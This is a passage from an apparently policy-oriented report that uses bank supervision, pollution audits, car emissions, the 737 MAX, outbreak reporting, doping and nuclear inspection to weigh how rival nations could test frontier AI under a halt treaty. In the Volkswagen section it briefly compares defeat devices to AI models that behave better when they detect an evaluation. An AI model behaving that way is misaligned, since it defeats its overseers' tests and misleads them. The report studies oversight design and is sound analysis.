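A joint supervisory team supervises each transferred bank. Its coordinator may not come from the bank's home country. The home authority provides a sub-coordinator, as does the authority of every other euro country where the bank has a substantial business. The examiners under them come from the ECB and the same national authorities. This arrangement is probably the best-developed working model of pooled testing by several governments.

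The number of home-country staff varied between teams, partly by accident. The ECB underestimated the work and ran short of staff, so in the first years the teams for its smaller banks consisted almost wholly of national staff under a foreign coordinator. When Haselmann and colleagues left these banks out, the rise in risk weights was 8.4 points instead of 7.1. They also compared middle-sized banks of similar complexity. Some had subsidiaries elsewhere in the euro area, which brought foreign examiners onto the team, while others had subsidiaries only outside the euro area. Risk weights rose by 2.2 points more at the banks with euro-area subsidiaries, although the home share of their teams was only about 3 percent lower. Across the euro area, banks whose teams had more outsiders raised the ratio of risk-weighted to total assets by 3.2 points more than other banks. The effect was about the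 same in the countries worst hit by the debt crisis.

The comparison of middle-sized banks covers few institutions, and a bank with offices in Paris and Milan may differ from one with offices in New York in ways unrelated to its examiners. Still, the results are consistent with each other, and they suggest that a foreign chair changes less than foreign examiners do. If so, an AI treaty that put a neutral official in charge of a home testing body's existing staff would leave much of the old leniency in place.

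To move from home supervision to joint teams, governments agreed to give the ECB power to demand documents, order more capital and impose penalties, backed by the European Union's courts. A bank therefore could not refuse to show its models to a Spanish examiner, but an AI developer in a country outside such an agreement could, and its government might support the refusal. The German study shows what a joint team does once it has access, but not whether rival powers would grant it.

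### Why local supervisors go easy

The remedy for leniency depends on its cause. Agarwal and colleagues tested three possible causes in the American data: concern for the local economy, a lack of skill or money, and capture by the banks.

Concern for the local economy had the largest effect. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its supervisors and the federal ones widened by about half. When house-price growth was one standard deviation lower, the gap widened by about a fifth. State supervisors were therefore most lenient in bad times, when banks most needed strict examiners. They may have feared that closing a local bank, or forcing it to sell to a bigger one from elsewhere, would lead to job losses and less credit.

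States that spent more of their budget on training, and states with more experienced examiners, also differed less from the federal supervisors. The size of the budget relative to the banks' assets and the number of examiners per bank made no difference. A government that wants stricter tests may therefore gain more by training its testers and hiring experienced ones than by increasing their number.

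The evidence for capture was weak. Neither convictions of officials nor rankings of state integrity predicted leniency. Agarwal and colleagues also tested the revolving-door hypothesis, that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of getting a job with one, using the CVs of former state examiners from a networking website. States whose examiners more often moved into finance were stricter. The researchers interpret such moves as a sign of ability. The result counts against a simple version of the revolving door, but a statewide average would be unlikely to reveal a favour from one examiner to one bank.

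The German results seem to contradict this. Haselmann and colleagues found that banks with heavy losses and banks with light ones reported the same risk weights for the same borrower. If supervisors had been protecting the local economy, they should have favoured the troubled banks, whose failure would have hurt it most. Only large banks got better terms. The researchers interpret this as self-interest by supervisors, since large banks can offer better jobs and spend more on lobbying.

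American state supervisors were also more lenient toward larger banks, by about 30 percent for each standard deviation of size. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this fits all three explanations, because a large bank pays more in fees to its state supervisor, employs and lends to more people, and is harder to understand. A leading AI developer has the last two features in an extreme form, so its home testing body could be lenient toward it without corruption. Rules against testers later working for developers would help against capture, but they would do little about a tester who sincerely worries that a halt will make the country lose its lead.

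The gap between state and federal examiners also depended on which part of the rating they were scoring. It was widest for the quality of a bank's management, at 0.12 points, and narrowest for its liquidity, at 0.06. Management leaves examiners the most room for discretion, while liquidity can largely be read off the accounts. Figure-skating judges likewise showed more bias where they had more discretion.

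### What strictness and distance cost

Outside supervisors know less than domestic ones, and Haselmann and colleagues measured the effect with the accuracy ratio of the banks' risk models. The ratio is 0 for a model that ranks borrowers at random and 1 for a model that ranks every borrower who later defaults as riskier than every one who doesn't. It rose from 0.52 to 0.58 at banks that stayed under German supervision and fell from 0.63 to 0.61 at the larger banks that moved to ECB supervision. The ECB-supervised banks' models also began to give borrowers more similar default probabilities, with a spread about 6 percent narrower than at the other banks. The ECB's teams had made the banks more cautious about all borrowers but no better at telling good ones from bad.

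The loss is small, and the transferred banks' models still ranked borrowers better than the smaller banks' models did. But the ECB could see everything the German authorities saw. A foreign AI tester with less access than the home body would probably lose more, and might respond in the same way, by treating every model as somewhat dangerous.

Stricter supervision of the transferred banks also shifted business to the banks still under German supervision. After 2014, the transferred banks cut their lending to a given firm by about 10 percent relative to the others, and their lending to the riskiest firms by a further 15 percent. They also sold most of their low-rated corporate bonds, which ended up with the smaller banks. Firms that had borrowed only from transferred banks had 8 to 10 percent less debt and about 2 percent lower employment than firms that had borrowed only from the others. Haselmann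 and colleagues are unsure whether this made the system safer, since small banks are easier to wind up when they fail but may manage risk less well.

A treaty with a compute threshold would have the same weakness as the €30 billion line. If joint teams tested only runs above the threshold and national bodies tested the rest, developers would have a reason to do their riskier work just below it.

Banks also prepared for the stricter examiner. In the American data, they began reporting more bad loans and lower profits in the two quarters before a federal visit. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the true gap between the supervisors is probably larger than they measured. A developer that knows when foreign testers are due could likewise prepare its model for their tests, which would make the gap in strictness between home and foreign testers look smaller than it is.

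Alternating between supervisors also has a drawback. Federal examiners had examined these banks every year before the alternation began. Agarwal and colleagues compared the banks with similar nationally chartered ones, whose supervision did not change, over the eight quarters on either side of the switch. Ratings improved by 0.08 points relative to the comparison group, and reported bad loans fell. The banks had probably not become sounder, since the later distress was worst where state supervisors were most lenient. For AI testing, this favours having the foreign tester present at every examination rather than every second one. Agarwal and colleagues similarly suggest that Europe set tripwires that automatically bring in the distant supervisor in hard times and for large banks.

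### Auditors the plant doesn't pay

Remedies for leniency include changing who examines and changing what the examiner gains from a lenient verdict. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution for the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of a different arrangement and published the results in 2013. A lottery placed about half of the more than 470 plants under the new rules. The trial assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on the accuracy of their readings.

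Under the old rules, auditors' readings bunched just below the legal limit, while many of the re-measurements came out above it. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant's reading when its pollution was over the limit. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the other plants, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. Because a lottery chose the plants, the difference is hard to explain by anything but the new rules. However, the trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the random assignment of auditors, the central pool or the re-checks.

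The fall in pollution is the most encouraging result for a halt treaty because it suggests that firms change their behavior when tests are honest. Developers that expected a strict test might take more care during training, so fewer halts would be needed.

Some of the trial's remedies would suit national testing bodies better than others. Paying auditors from a central pool counters a commercial motive, the auditor's wish to be hired again. A national testing body is lenient for its country's sake, and it would remain so if an international fund paid its bills. Re-checks look more promising, because any lenient tester would risk exposure, whatever its motive. Gujarat's auditors took a great many readings, so re-measuring a sample was enough to keep them careful. But with eight frontier models a year, a treaty that re-checked one in five would cover only one or two, and it would do better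 to re-check them all.

The regulator behind the trial wanted accurate figures and could close a plant that turned its auditor away. Rival powers would have to agree on who runs the lottery that assigns auditors and who holds the money to pay them, and either power could refuse to admit the auditor assigned to it.

### Agreements between sovereign supervisors

Countries that keep their own bank supervisors can still agree to cooperate. In *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision*, Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2022) collected such agreements among 93 countries. By 2013, 522 of the 4,278 possible country pairs, about 12 percent, had one. Where Beck and colleagues could establish the type, 142 pairs had agreed to share information and allow on-site inspections, 220 had a college of supervisors, 51 had a plan for handling crises, and 28 had a common supervisor. In a college of supervisors,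 the authorities responsible for a bank coordinate their work.

To test whether the agreements work, they followed 197 international banks from 1995 to 2013 and calculated how much of each bank's foreign business lay in countries whose supervisors had an agreement with its home supervisor. They measured stability by how large a loss the bank could absorb relative to the usual swings in its profits. When coverage was one standard deviation higher, or about 45 percentage points, a bank's stability score was about 24 percent higher. The gain came from steadier profits rather than more capital, which fits the idea that supervisors who share information can see risky assets that each would miss alone. The link was more than twice as strong where the law required an outside auditor to check the accounts.

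The whole effect came from the smaller half of the banks, whose scores were about 53 percent higher. Among the larger half, cooperation made no measurable difference, perhaps because those banks were too complex for the supervisors to follow. Frontier AI developers are few and large, and their models are hard to understand, so they look more like the larger banks.

Supervisors might also sign cooperation agreements because their banks are already safe, or because those banks are in trouble. To account for this, Beck and colleagues used votes in the United Nations General Assembly, since countries that vote alike are more likely to sign and a single bank can hardly influence how its country votes. The part of cooperation that voting predicts was still linked to more stable banks, though the result only just reached the usual level of statistical significance. Beck and colleagues say they can't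 prove causation.

Because of the same device, little can be learned from the study about rivals. The device relies on politically close countries cooperating more, so the estimate describes the effect of agreements between countries that already get along. Less similar countries were also less likely to sign, with each standard deviation of difference in matters such as voting, language and distance lowering the chance of an agreement by 6 percentage points, half the average rate. Stronger links between two countries' banks and markets raised the chance by 9 points, because each then had more to lose from the other's mistakes.

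Rival AI powers would be far apart on the first measure and, if the catastrophic risks are real, close together on the second. Any agreement they signed might resemble a supervisory college for a single developer. Beck and colleagues found that colleges were the most common type of banking agreement they could identify, and suggest that a college is easier to arrange because it can cover just one bank. The home supervisor would still make the judgment, but the other supervisors would be present to question it.

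## Case histories: cars, aircraft, disease outbreaks and doping

Unlike the banks with two supervisors, most products and events get a single official verdict, and outsiders learn how a government reached it only if something goes wrong and somebody investigates. Such investigations exist for cars, aircraft, disease outbreaks and doping. They give few error rates, but they show which questions a national authority failed to ask and what other governments did when they stopped trusting its verdicts.

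### Cars: Volkswagen and Fiat

A carmaker can sell a new model throughout the European Union once one member state's authority has approved it. Volkswagen got many of its approvals from the German authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), which answers to the transport ministry. If the KBA had found a fault in Volkswagen's diesel engines, it would have had to order a recall of millions of cars built by one of Germany's largest employers.

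Volkswagen had deliberately fitted its diesel engines with a defeat device, software that recognised the laboratory test and cleaned the exhaust properly only while the test lasted. American regulators exposed it in September 2015, after researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of cars on ordinary roads. The American case covered about 590,000 diesel vehicles, according to European Sources Online. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to two settlements worth billions of dollars.

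European authorities had missed the software for years. A European Parliament committee of inquiry concluded that governments and the European Commission had known for more than a decade that diesel cars' nitrogen oxide emissions on the road differed markedly from laboratory results. According to L24's summary of the findings, *Car emissions MEPs urge EU Commission and member states to clean up*, no national authority had suspected or looked for a defeat device, and all had run only the standard tests. Gerben-Jan Gerbrandy, one of the committee's two rapporteurs, told EUbusiness that the problems were due to "undue delays in decision-making, negligence and maladministration".

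The KBA's failure looks like home leniency, but authorities with much less at stake failed in the same way. Energy Live News' *Italy faces EU legal action over Fiat Chrysler emissions* (2017) noted that Britain had also approved Volkswagen vehicles with the illegal software. A tester that runs only the standard test will miss a device built to recognise that test, whoever made the car. AI testers have the same difficulty with a model that behaves better when it detects an evaluation. It is also possible that several governments with diesel industries preferred not to ask why the road results were so bad. That would be leniency too, but because those governments shared it, adding more of the same testers would not have corrected it.

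The KBA's conduct after the exposure is mixed evidence of leniency. In October 2015 it ordered a recall of about 2.4 million Volkswagens in Germany, which a captured regulator would be unlikely to do. But Germany did not use the penalties in its vehicle approval law, and in December 2016 the Commission opened legal action against it, Britain and other states over this. The €1 billion fine that Volkswagen received in Germany in 2018 came from prosecutors, who had no role in approving the cars.

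After the scandal Germany tested other makers' diesels, and its transport ministry concluded that some Fiat Chrysler cars contained illegal software, naming the Fiat 500X, the Fiat Doblò and the Jeep Renegade. Italy, whose authority had approved the cars, denied that the 500X had a defeat device, and EUobserver reported that Germany then asked the Commission to mediate. In January 2017, according to ANSA's *Berlin wants 500, Doblò, Jeep-Renegade FCA recalls* (2017), a Commission spokesperson complained that the Commission had repeatedly asked Italy for convincing answers and that time was running out. The mediation ended in March with no public result. In May the Italian transport minister, Graziano Delrio, asked for a postponement because, according to Arab News' *EU starts action against Italy over Fiat Chrysler emissions*, the Commission had asked Italy nothing further since the mediation.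 The Commission still opened a case against Italy on 17 May.

The two governments disagreed about law as well as facts. EU rules allow software that reduces exhaust cleaning if the engine would otherwise be damaged. According to ANSA's *EC opens FCA infringement procedure* (2017), the Commission said that Fiat Chrysler had not justified the technical need for its device, and that Italy had to clarify whether it had failed to order corrections and impose penalties. In 2017, Italian officials could in good faith have read the exception generously, because the EU's Court of Justice did not rule until December 2020 that preventing an engine from clogging or ageing does not justify such software.

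Germany had a motive to be harsh on a foreign rival, since a scandal at Fiat would make Volkswagen look less exceptional. The Commission had no carmaker of its own to protect, and it agreed with part of the German complaint, which makes rivalry a less likely explanation for the complaint. The Commission was also slow. Autovista24's *EU calls on Italy to uphold emissions fines* reported that it was still only at the stage of a reasoned opinion, the last formal warning before a lawsuit, after Fiat Chrysler had become part of Stellantis in 2021. A process that takes more than three years to reach a final warning would be of little use in an AI treaty, because a training run lasts months.

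When the Commission opened the Italian case, its industry commissioner, Elżbieta Bieńkowska, said that enforcement "can no longer be left solely to individual Member States" (European Commission, *Car emissions*). Parliament asked for stronger EU oversight and for road tests at many temperatures, altitudes and speeds. Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, leaves the first approval with national authorities but allows the Commission to test cars already on the market, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. It also requires national authorities to check a minimum number of cars every year.

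This second check is possible because anyone can buy a car. The Commission's engineers can get one from a dealer and drive it around with instruments attached, without telling the manufacturer. A foreign tester can't do the same with an AI model that is still in training, because it isn't for sale.

### Aircraft: the 737 MAX

In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, the latest version of a jet that entered service in the 1960s. Regulators elsewhere had long accepted FAA certificates with only limited checks of their own. Boeing, one of America's largest exporters, needed the plane to compete with a new, more fuel-efficient jet from its European rival Airbus, and an objection from the FAA would have delayed it.

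Much of what outsiders know about the certification comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which reports the findings of a panel from the FAA, the US space agency NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The panel did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities practise, but it found that the FAA knew too little about one function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

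MCAS automatically pushes the nose of the aircraft down. Boeing designed it for sharp turns at high speed, then extended it to low speed, which made a fairly harmless function much more aggressive. The safety assessments in the certification file were not consistently updated to reflect these changes. During certification, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that assesses pilots' training needs was not fully aware of it.

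On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. The FAA ordered an emergency change to the flight manual on 7 November and let the planes keep flying. Within weeks its analysts estimated that the fault, left uncorrected, might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A US House committee made the estimate public a year later. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, bringing the deaths from the two crashes to 346. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, investigators suspected that the flight-control software MCAS had pushed the planes down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated a stall.

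China ordered its airlines to ground the 737 MAX on 11 March, and Indonesia followed later that day. On 12 March Singapore and Australia suspended 737 MAX flights. Britain and several other European countries then did the same, and by evening the whole European Union had. The FAA still said that day that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada suspended flights on 13 March, after satellite data suggested similarities between the two flights that had crashed. The United States followed within hours, citing refined satellite data and new evidence from the crash site.

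The home regulator, the FAA, was the last major regulator to act. It says it waited for data and acted when the data arrived. Canada, which did not build the plane, waited almost as long for the same reason, which supports the FAA's defence. The FAA may have required stronger evidence than the others did, but four months had passed since the first crash, and it already had an alarming estimate of its own.

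The foreign regulators may also have had motives other than safety. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing jet, and Airbus is European. But a grounding hurts the airlines of the country that orders it, and Chinese airlines had more 737 MAX aircraft than those of any other country. This made the regulators' suspicion of the plane more credible, and the suspicion proved right. In a later summary of its review, the FAA (2022) listed safety issues that included the reliance on a single sensor, the repeated MCAS commands and the amount of control MCAS had over the tail.

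The joint review is a rare example of rivals examining a national authority's work at that authority's invitation. The FAA set it up in June 2019, and none of the FAA staff assigned to it had taken part in the certification. Its independent chair was a former head of the US accident investigation board. The team met in person for a total of four weeks and spent two weeks reviewing certification documents held by Boeing. Under the charter, any member could make a recommendation without the others' consent.

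The panel included officials from China and the European Union, but its conclusions were not hostile. It praised the US record of one airline passenger death in more than ten years. It attributed the failure mostly to out-of-date rules, fragmented documents, and too few experienced engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. It also noted reports of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work. However, the FAA made clear that the panel was not there to advise on whether the plane should fly again, so its members had no decision to fight over.

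A shortage of engineers is a different problem from favouritism, but outsiders find it hard to tell the two apart because a government chooses how many engineers to hire. The best evidence of favouritism came from the House committee's final report in September 2020, which described FAA managers overruling their own technical experts at Boeing's request in disputes over other parts of its aircraft.

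AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the panel's findings a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy among aviation regulators, and later events support that. The FAA cleared the corrected 737 Max in November 2020. The European regulator approved it in January 2021, after its own review and test flights. Canada approved it the same month but required an extra cockpit procedure that the FAA had not. China did not approve it until December 2021. In earlier years, most of these authorities would probably have followed the FAA within days.

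Each of these countries could act alone because it controls its own airspace. A government that distrusts another country's AI tests can keep the model out of its own market but can't stop its training, so it has no equivalent of the Chinese order of 11 March.

### Disease outbreaks

The World Health Organization (WHO) depends largely on governments to report outbreaks on their own territory, so each government acts as its own tester. The rules WHO members adopted in 1951 required them to report cholera, yellow fever and plague within 24 hours. WHO could not enforce this, and *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* describes governments that stayed silent because they feared an overreaction that would hurt travel and trade. The current International Health Regulations, which members agreed in 2005, cover any event that might become an international emergency. A government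 has 48 hours to assess such an event and another 24 to notify WHO.

The harm a country suffers from honestly reporting an outbreak comes mostly from other countries' reactions. About a quarter of states imposed trade or travel measures in response to the H1N1 influenza of 2009 and to Ebola in 2014, although WHO held that such measures added little protection. In November 2021 South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus soon after its scientists had identified it. Within two days Britain and other countries had suspended flights from southern Africa, which showed other governments that prompt reporting can lead to travel restrictions.

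Since the first sanitary conference in 1851, international rules have been meant to limit the trade a country loses when it reports an outbreak. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* cites the legal scholar David Fidler, who describes a "classical regime" built on two principles: states notify each other of disease, and in return they limit health measures that harm trade. The second principle has been harder to enforce, because a government that closes its border can always claim that it acted out of caution.

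SARS is the best-known case of late reporting. On 11 February 2003 China's health ministry reported 300 cases and 5 deaths to WHO. It later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun on 16 November 2002, 87 days earlier. Late in February an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong, and the disease eventually reached 29 countries and infected more than 8,000 people. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak* puts the cost to the world economy at $30 billion to $100 billion. The delay includes both the time Chinese doctors needed to recognise a new disease and the time officials kept quiet about it, and the dates alone don't show how long each lasted.

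The political scientist Catherine Worsnop tried to separate governments' inability to report disease outbreaks from their unwillingness. She compiled data on how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, and found that both poor surveillance and unwillingness to report contributed to delays. Better laboratories would therefore not have removed governments' reason to conceal outbreaks. Her data are observational, and researchers have to infer a government's willingness to report. But the data cover many outbreaks, including little-known ones, and none of the other cases here has that breadth.

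Weak capacity is still an innocent cause of delay. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, field epidemiologists named too few staff, a lack of diagnostic tests and logistical problems among the main obstacles. They also named political and bureaucratic obstacles. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compared the dates of WHO reports with those of ProMED-mail, which circulates informal outbreak reports. The gap was narrower after the 2005 Regulations, and its size was related to both civil liberties and a country's level of development. Freer countries also tend to be richer, so both factors could be at work, and the study could not account for better communications.

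Governments also partly choose how much they are able to detect. A government that fears trade bans has a reason to spend less on disease surveillance, because it can't be blamed for hiding an outbreak it never detected. Similarly, a small elicitation budget at an AI testing body would protect the government from blame for hiding capabilities the body never found.

WHO's members began revising the old rules in 1995, after what *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions* calls inconsistent compliance during outbreaks of cholera in Peru, plague in India and Ebola in Zaire. Affected countries had broken the rules on reporting outbreaks, and others the rules on responding to them. The 2005 Regulations let WHO use information from unofficial sources and ask the government concerned to verify it, so a government gains less by hiding an outbreak that its newspapers or doctors will report. The Regulations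 also ask countries that go beyond WHO's advice to justify their restrictions, but this placed little burden on Britain and the others in 2021.

A reward for reporting may do more than a limit on the penalty. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines meningitis reports from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After a large outbreak linked to the pilgrimage to Mecca in 1987, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements, which gave countries a reason not to report. After another outbreak in 1996, a new international scheme supplied vaccines to countries that reported one. Reporting fell after the first change and rose after the second among countries that had not reported before. Both shifts were in the expected direction, but other things changed in Africa over those decades, so they do not prove that the incentives were the cause.

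A country that reports an outbreak bears nearly all the resulting losses, as does a country whose tester reports a danger under an own-firm halt. The meningitis result suggests that, under either an own-firm or a collective halt, treaty members could compensate a country whose tester finds a danger, for example with access to computing power or help in fixing the model.

### Doping: 23 Chinese swimmers

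National anti-doping agencies test many of their own countries' athletes, and international sports federations test others. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and the Olympic movement fund jointly, sets the rules and can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport against a national agency's decision. Some proposed AI treaties would divide the work in much the same way, with an international body supervising national regulators.

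Between 1 and 3 January 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers produced 28 positive tests for trimetazidine, a heart drug banned in sport. If the Chinese anti-doping agency, CHINADA, had found the swimmers at fault, China could have lost much of its swimming team for the Tokyo Olympics that July. CHINADA concluded that they had eaten contaminated food, and reported traces of the drug in their hotel's kitchen. None of them received even a provisional suspension. Nobody announced the positive tests, and some of the swimmers won gold medals in Tokyo.

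WADA received the decision on 15 June and chose on 31 July not to appeal, according to *Case of the 23 swimmers who tested positive for trimetazidine* (Cottier, 2024). By then the Olympic swimming events were almost over. SwimSwam reported that one of WADA's scientists had doubts about how the contamination was supposed to have happened. The public learned of the case only in April 2024, from news reports and a German television documentary.

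The contamination account could be true. So many positive tests in three days at one competition suggest a common source, which could have been a contaminated kitchen or an organised doping programme. WADA could not easily have tested the kitchen itself, months later and in China, so it had to decide whether to challenge an account that it could neither confirm nor refute. A government that receives a clean result from another country's AI testing body would often be in the same position.

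American officials and the US Anti-Doping Agency accused WADA of letting China off. WADA appointed a Swiss prosecutor, Eric Cottier, to examine whether it had shown bias and whether its decision not to appeal had been reasonable. In his final report, *Investigation report in relation to 28 positive tests for Trimetazidine*, Cottier (2024) found that WADA had worked independently and professionally. He also found that CHINADA had not applied certain rules of the World Anti-Doping Code. He called this regrettable but thought it did not change the outcome or the acceptance of the contamination hypothesis.

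WADA, the accused body, selected the investigator, so the weight of his findings depends on how far one trusts him. Business Recorder's *Investigator backs WADA's handling of Chinese swimmers case* (2024) reported that he also criticised WADA for not challenging CHINADA over the procedures it had skipped, which an obedient investigator might have left out. The critics were not persuaded, and athletes' groups and the US agency responded sharply, according to the South China Morning Post. By then eleven of the swimmers had competed at the Paris Olympics. WADA later approved changes to its rules and procedures based on his findings, including those on contamination that affects a whole group.

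The United States responded by withholding its dues to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA). It has paid none since 2023, under a Democratic and then a Republican president, and by November 2026 it owed $11,425,221, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). The Olympic movement matches what governments pay, so losing the US contribution of about $4 million a year could reduce WADA's income by around $8 million, or 14 percent of its 2027 budget.

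American law now makes payment of WADA's dues conditional on an audit by outside experts showing that its governing bodies are doing their duty. WADA has refused. In WTOP News' *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand* (2026), its president, Witold Bańka, listed the audits WADA already undergoes and insisted that dues can't be conditional. In Hindustan Times' *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues*, WADA argued that chaos would follow if every government attached conditions. Both sides have a point. A body that depends on its members' money can't judge them freely if they may stop paying when they dislike a verdict, but a member that suspects the body of favouring a rival has few other ways to press for an inquiry.

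The United States also lost its seat on WADA's executive committee because it withheld the money. WADA has considered barring officials of governments that withhold dues from major sporting events, which could have included an American president at the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. Los Angeles Times' *WADA to weigh barring Trump, U.S. officials from L.A. Olympics* (2026) quoted a former American committee member who doubted that a Swiss foundation could keep a US president away from anything. WADA said the rule would not be retroactive and so would not apply to the Los Angeles Games, and in March it postponed the decision to September.

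The September meeting did produce a reform on home testers. From January 2027, the host country's anti-doping agency may not plan the tests at an Olympic Games or choose which athletes to test, and host-country staff may not test their own country's athletes unless any other arrangement is impracticable. The American drug policy director, Sara Carter, had urged Olympic officials to vote against the reform because of the cost and logistics at Los Angeles, according to *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Xinhua is not a neutral source, but A Mile A Minute also reported that the board had approved limits on host agencies, and WADA's director general acknowledged the worries about cost. The committee voted unanimously, which was easier because it had no American member.

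The rule covers the Olympic and Paralympic Games, and international federations may adopt it for their major events. It does not cover the tests that national agencies run at home the rest of the year. If another group of athletes tested positive at a Chinese competition, CHINADA would handle the cases much as it did in 2021, although under clearer rules and probably with more attention from WADA.

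As of late November 2026, the dispute is deadlocked. WADA still operates and has approved a larger budget. But its risk committee now regards finances as the agency's biggest risk, according to *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026). The United States remains in the system without paying or voting. A halt treaty could weaken in the same way if a large member stopped funding the testing body but did not formally withdraw.

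### Which cases show leniency

Home leniency can be shown clearly only if an outsider judged the same evidence more strictly. The Fiat dispute comes closest to this, because Germany and later the European Commission wanted action that Italy did not take. However, Germany has carmakers that compete with Fiat, and the law was open to argument at the time. In the Volkswagen case, only Germany's reluctance to impose penalties suggests that it protected its own firm, since authorities throughout Europe had missed the software used to cheat emissions tests.

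The 737 MAX inquiries provide strong evidence of weak oversight and some evidence of deference to Boeing, but they don't show how the FAA would have treated the same design from Airbus. Outbreak reporting is the only case with evidence of a general pattern, and part of that pattern is unwillingness to report. The Chinese swimmers' case remains mostly a matter of suspicion. CHINADA broke procedural rules in its own athletes' favour, but nobody has shown that the swimmers doped or that WADA favoured China. Russia is the proven example of corrupt domestic testing in sport. *US Tensions With WADA Continue Against An Olympic Backdrop* (Weingarten, 2026) recounts that WADA's 2015 investigation described false urine samples and bribed anti-doping officials.

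Scandals alone can't establish how common lenient verdicts are, because the share that outsiders uncover is unknown. Suppose national authorities give 1,000 verdicts on domestic products and four become scandals. If outsiders uncover half of all lenient verdicts, there were about eight, but if they uncover one in a hundred, there were about 400. The comparisons of American bank examiners avoid this problem because they also include uneventful examinations.

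These cases also overrepresent leniency that caused visible harm or that outsiders could measure. American researchers could put instruments on a Volkswagen, and crashes forced the inquiries into the 737 MAX. Leniency would rarely become a scandal if it caused no visible harm and nobody abroad could repeat the test, and most of an AI testing body's work is done under those conditions. Public accusations also come mainly from competitors, as when Germany accused Italy or the United States accused China. Friendly governments may be just as lenient toward their own firms without anyone complaining.

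## Shared inspection in arms control: two neighbours, chemical weapons and nuclear tests

Arms control deals with objects that governments hide from each other, as they may one day hide their most advanced AI models. Some governments have still let foreigners check these objects. Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends suspicious samples to laboratories in different countries, and the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban gives every member the same measurements.

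### Argentines in Brazil, Brazilians in Argentina

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil were both developing uranium enrichment outside international inspection. An enrichment plant can make both reactor fuel and material for a bomb. That decade, civilian governments replaced military ones in both countries, and the two presidents began visiting each other's enrichment sites. Brazil's armed forces had also run a secret programme, which President Fernando Collor de Mello openly repudiated in 1990, according to Iran Watch's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*. In July 1991 the two countries created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

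Each government wanted to show the other that it was not building a bomb, and neither faced a threat that would have justified the expense of one. Foreign governments were also pressing both to accept inspections. Both regarded the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as unfair and had stayed out of it. A shared agency let them open their plants to inspection without joining the treaty first.

Each country reports how much nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors then compare these reports with the material, measure it with portable instruments and take samples for laboratory analysis. They leave seals and cameras so that nobody can move the material unnoticed between visits. Argentines inspect the Brazilian sites and Brazilians inspect the Argentine ones. Most of what follows comes from ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

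| ABACC's work in 2024 | At Argentine sites | At Brazilian sites |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities covered | 50 | 25 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 |
| Of these, unannounced | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check a plant's design | 39 | 22 |
| Inspectors' working days | 156 | 387 |

The 543 working days equal about two and a half people inspecting full-time. ABACC had 100 inspectors on its list, 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine, and called on 55 of them. The inspectors normally work in their own country's nuclear industry and leave it for single missions. Their governments nominate them, and a commission with two members from each country appoints them. The permanent secretariat has six Argentines and six Brazilians, and its two senior officers take turns in the top post, switching every year. In 2025 ABACC carried out 119 inspections with 98 inspectors.

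No inspector works on plants in their own country, which limits leniency toward the home side. The two neighbours could still agree to overlook each other's violations, as skating judges traded votes, and sharing an agency would make this easier. The IAEA is a check on such a deal because, under a four-party agreement in force since 1994, its inspectors visit the same plants, often together with ABACC's, and it draws its own conclusions.

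Reciprocity limits how harshly rivals inspect each other. An Argentine inspector who invents a discrepancy in Brazil can expect a Brazilian to look just as hard for one in Argentina. An invented discrepancy is also easy to expose, because someone else can reweigh the uranium. From April to September 2024, Brazil was moving spent fuel from its Angra 2 reactor into dry storage, which required inspectors there almost continuously. This helps explain why Argentine inspectors spent two and a half times as many days in Brazil that year as Brazilians spent in Argentina, a gap that might otherwise look like severity.

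ABACC found no violation in 2024. In the earlier example, a run of clean results lowered trust because country A believed that one model in ten was dangerous. Argentina has no comparable reason to think that one Brazilian plant in ten is diverting uranium. Argentina and Brazil had both given up the bomb before they let inspectors in, so the inspections confirmed a choice they had already made. The United States and China have made no such choice about frontier AI.

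### A screen around the centrifuges

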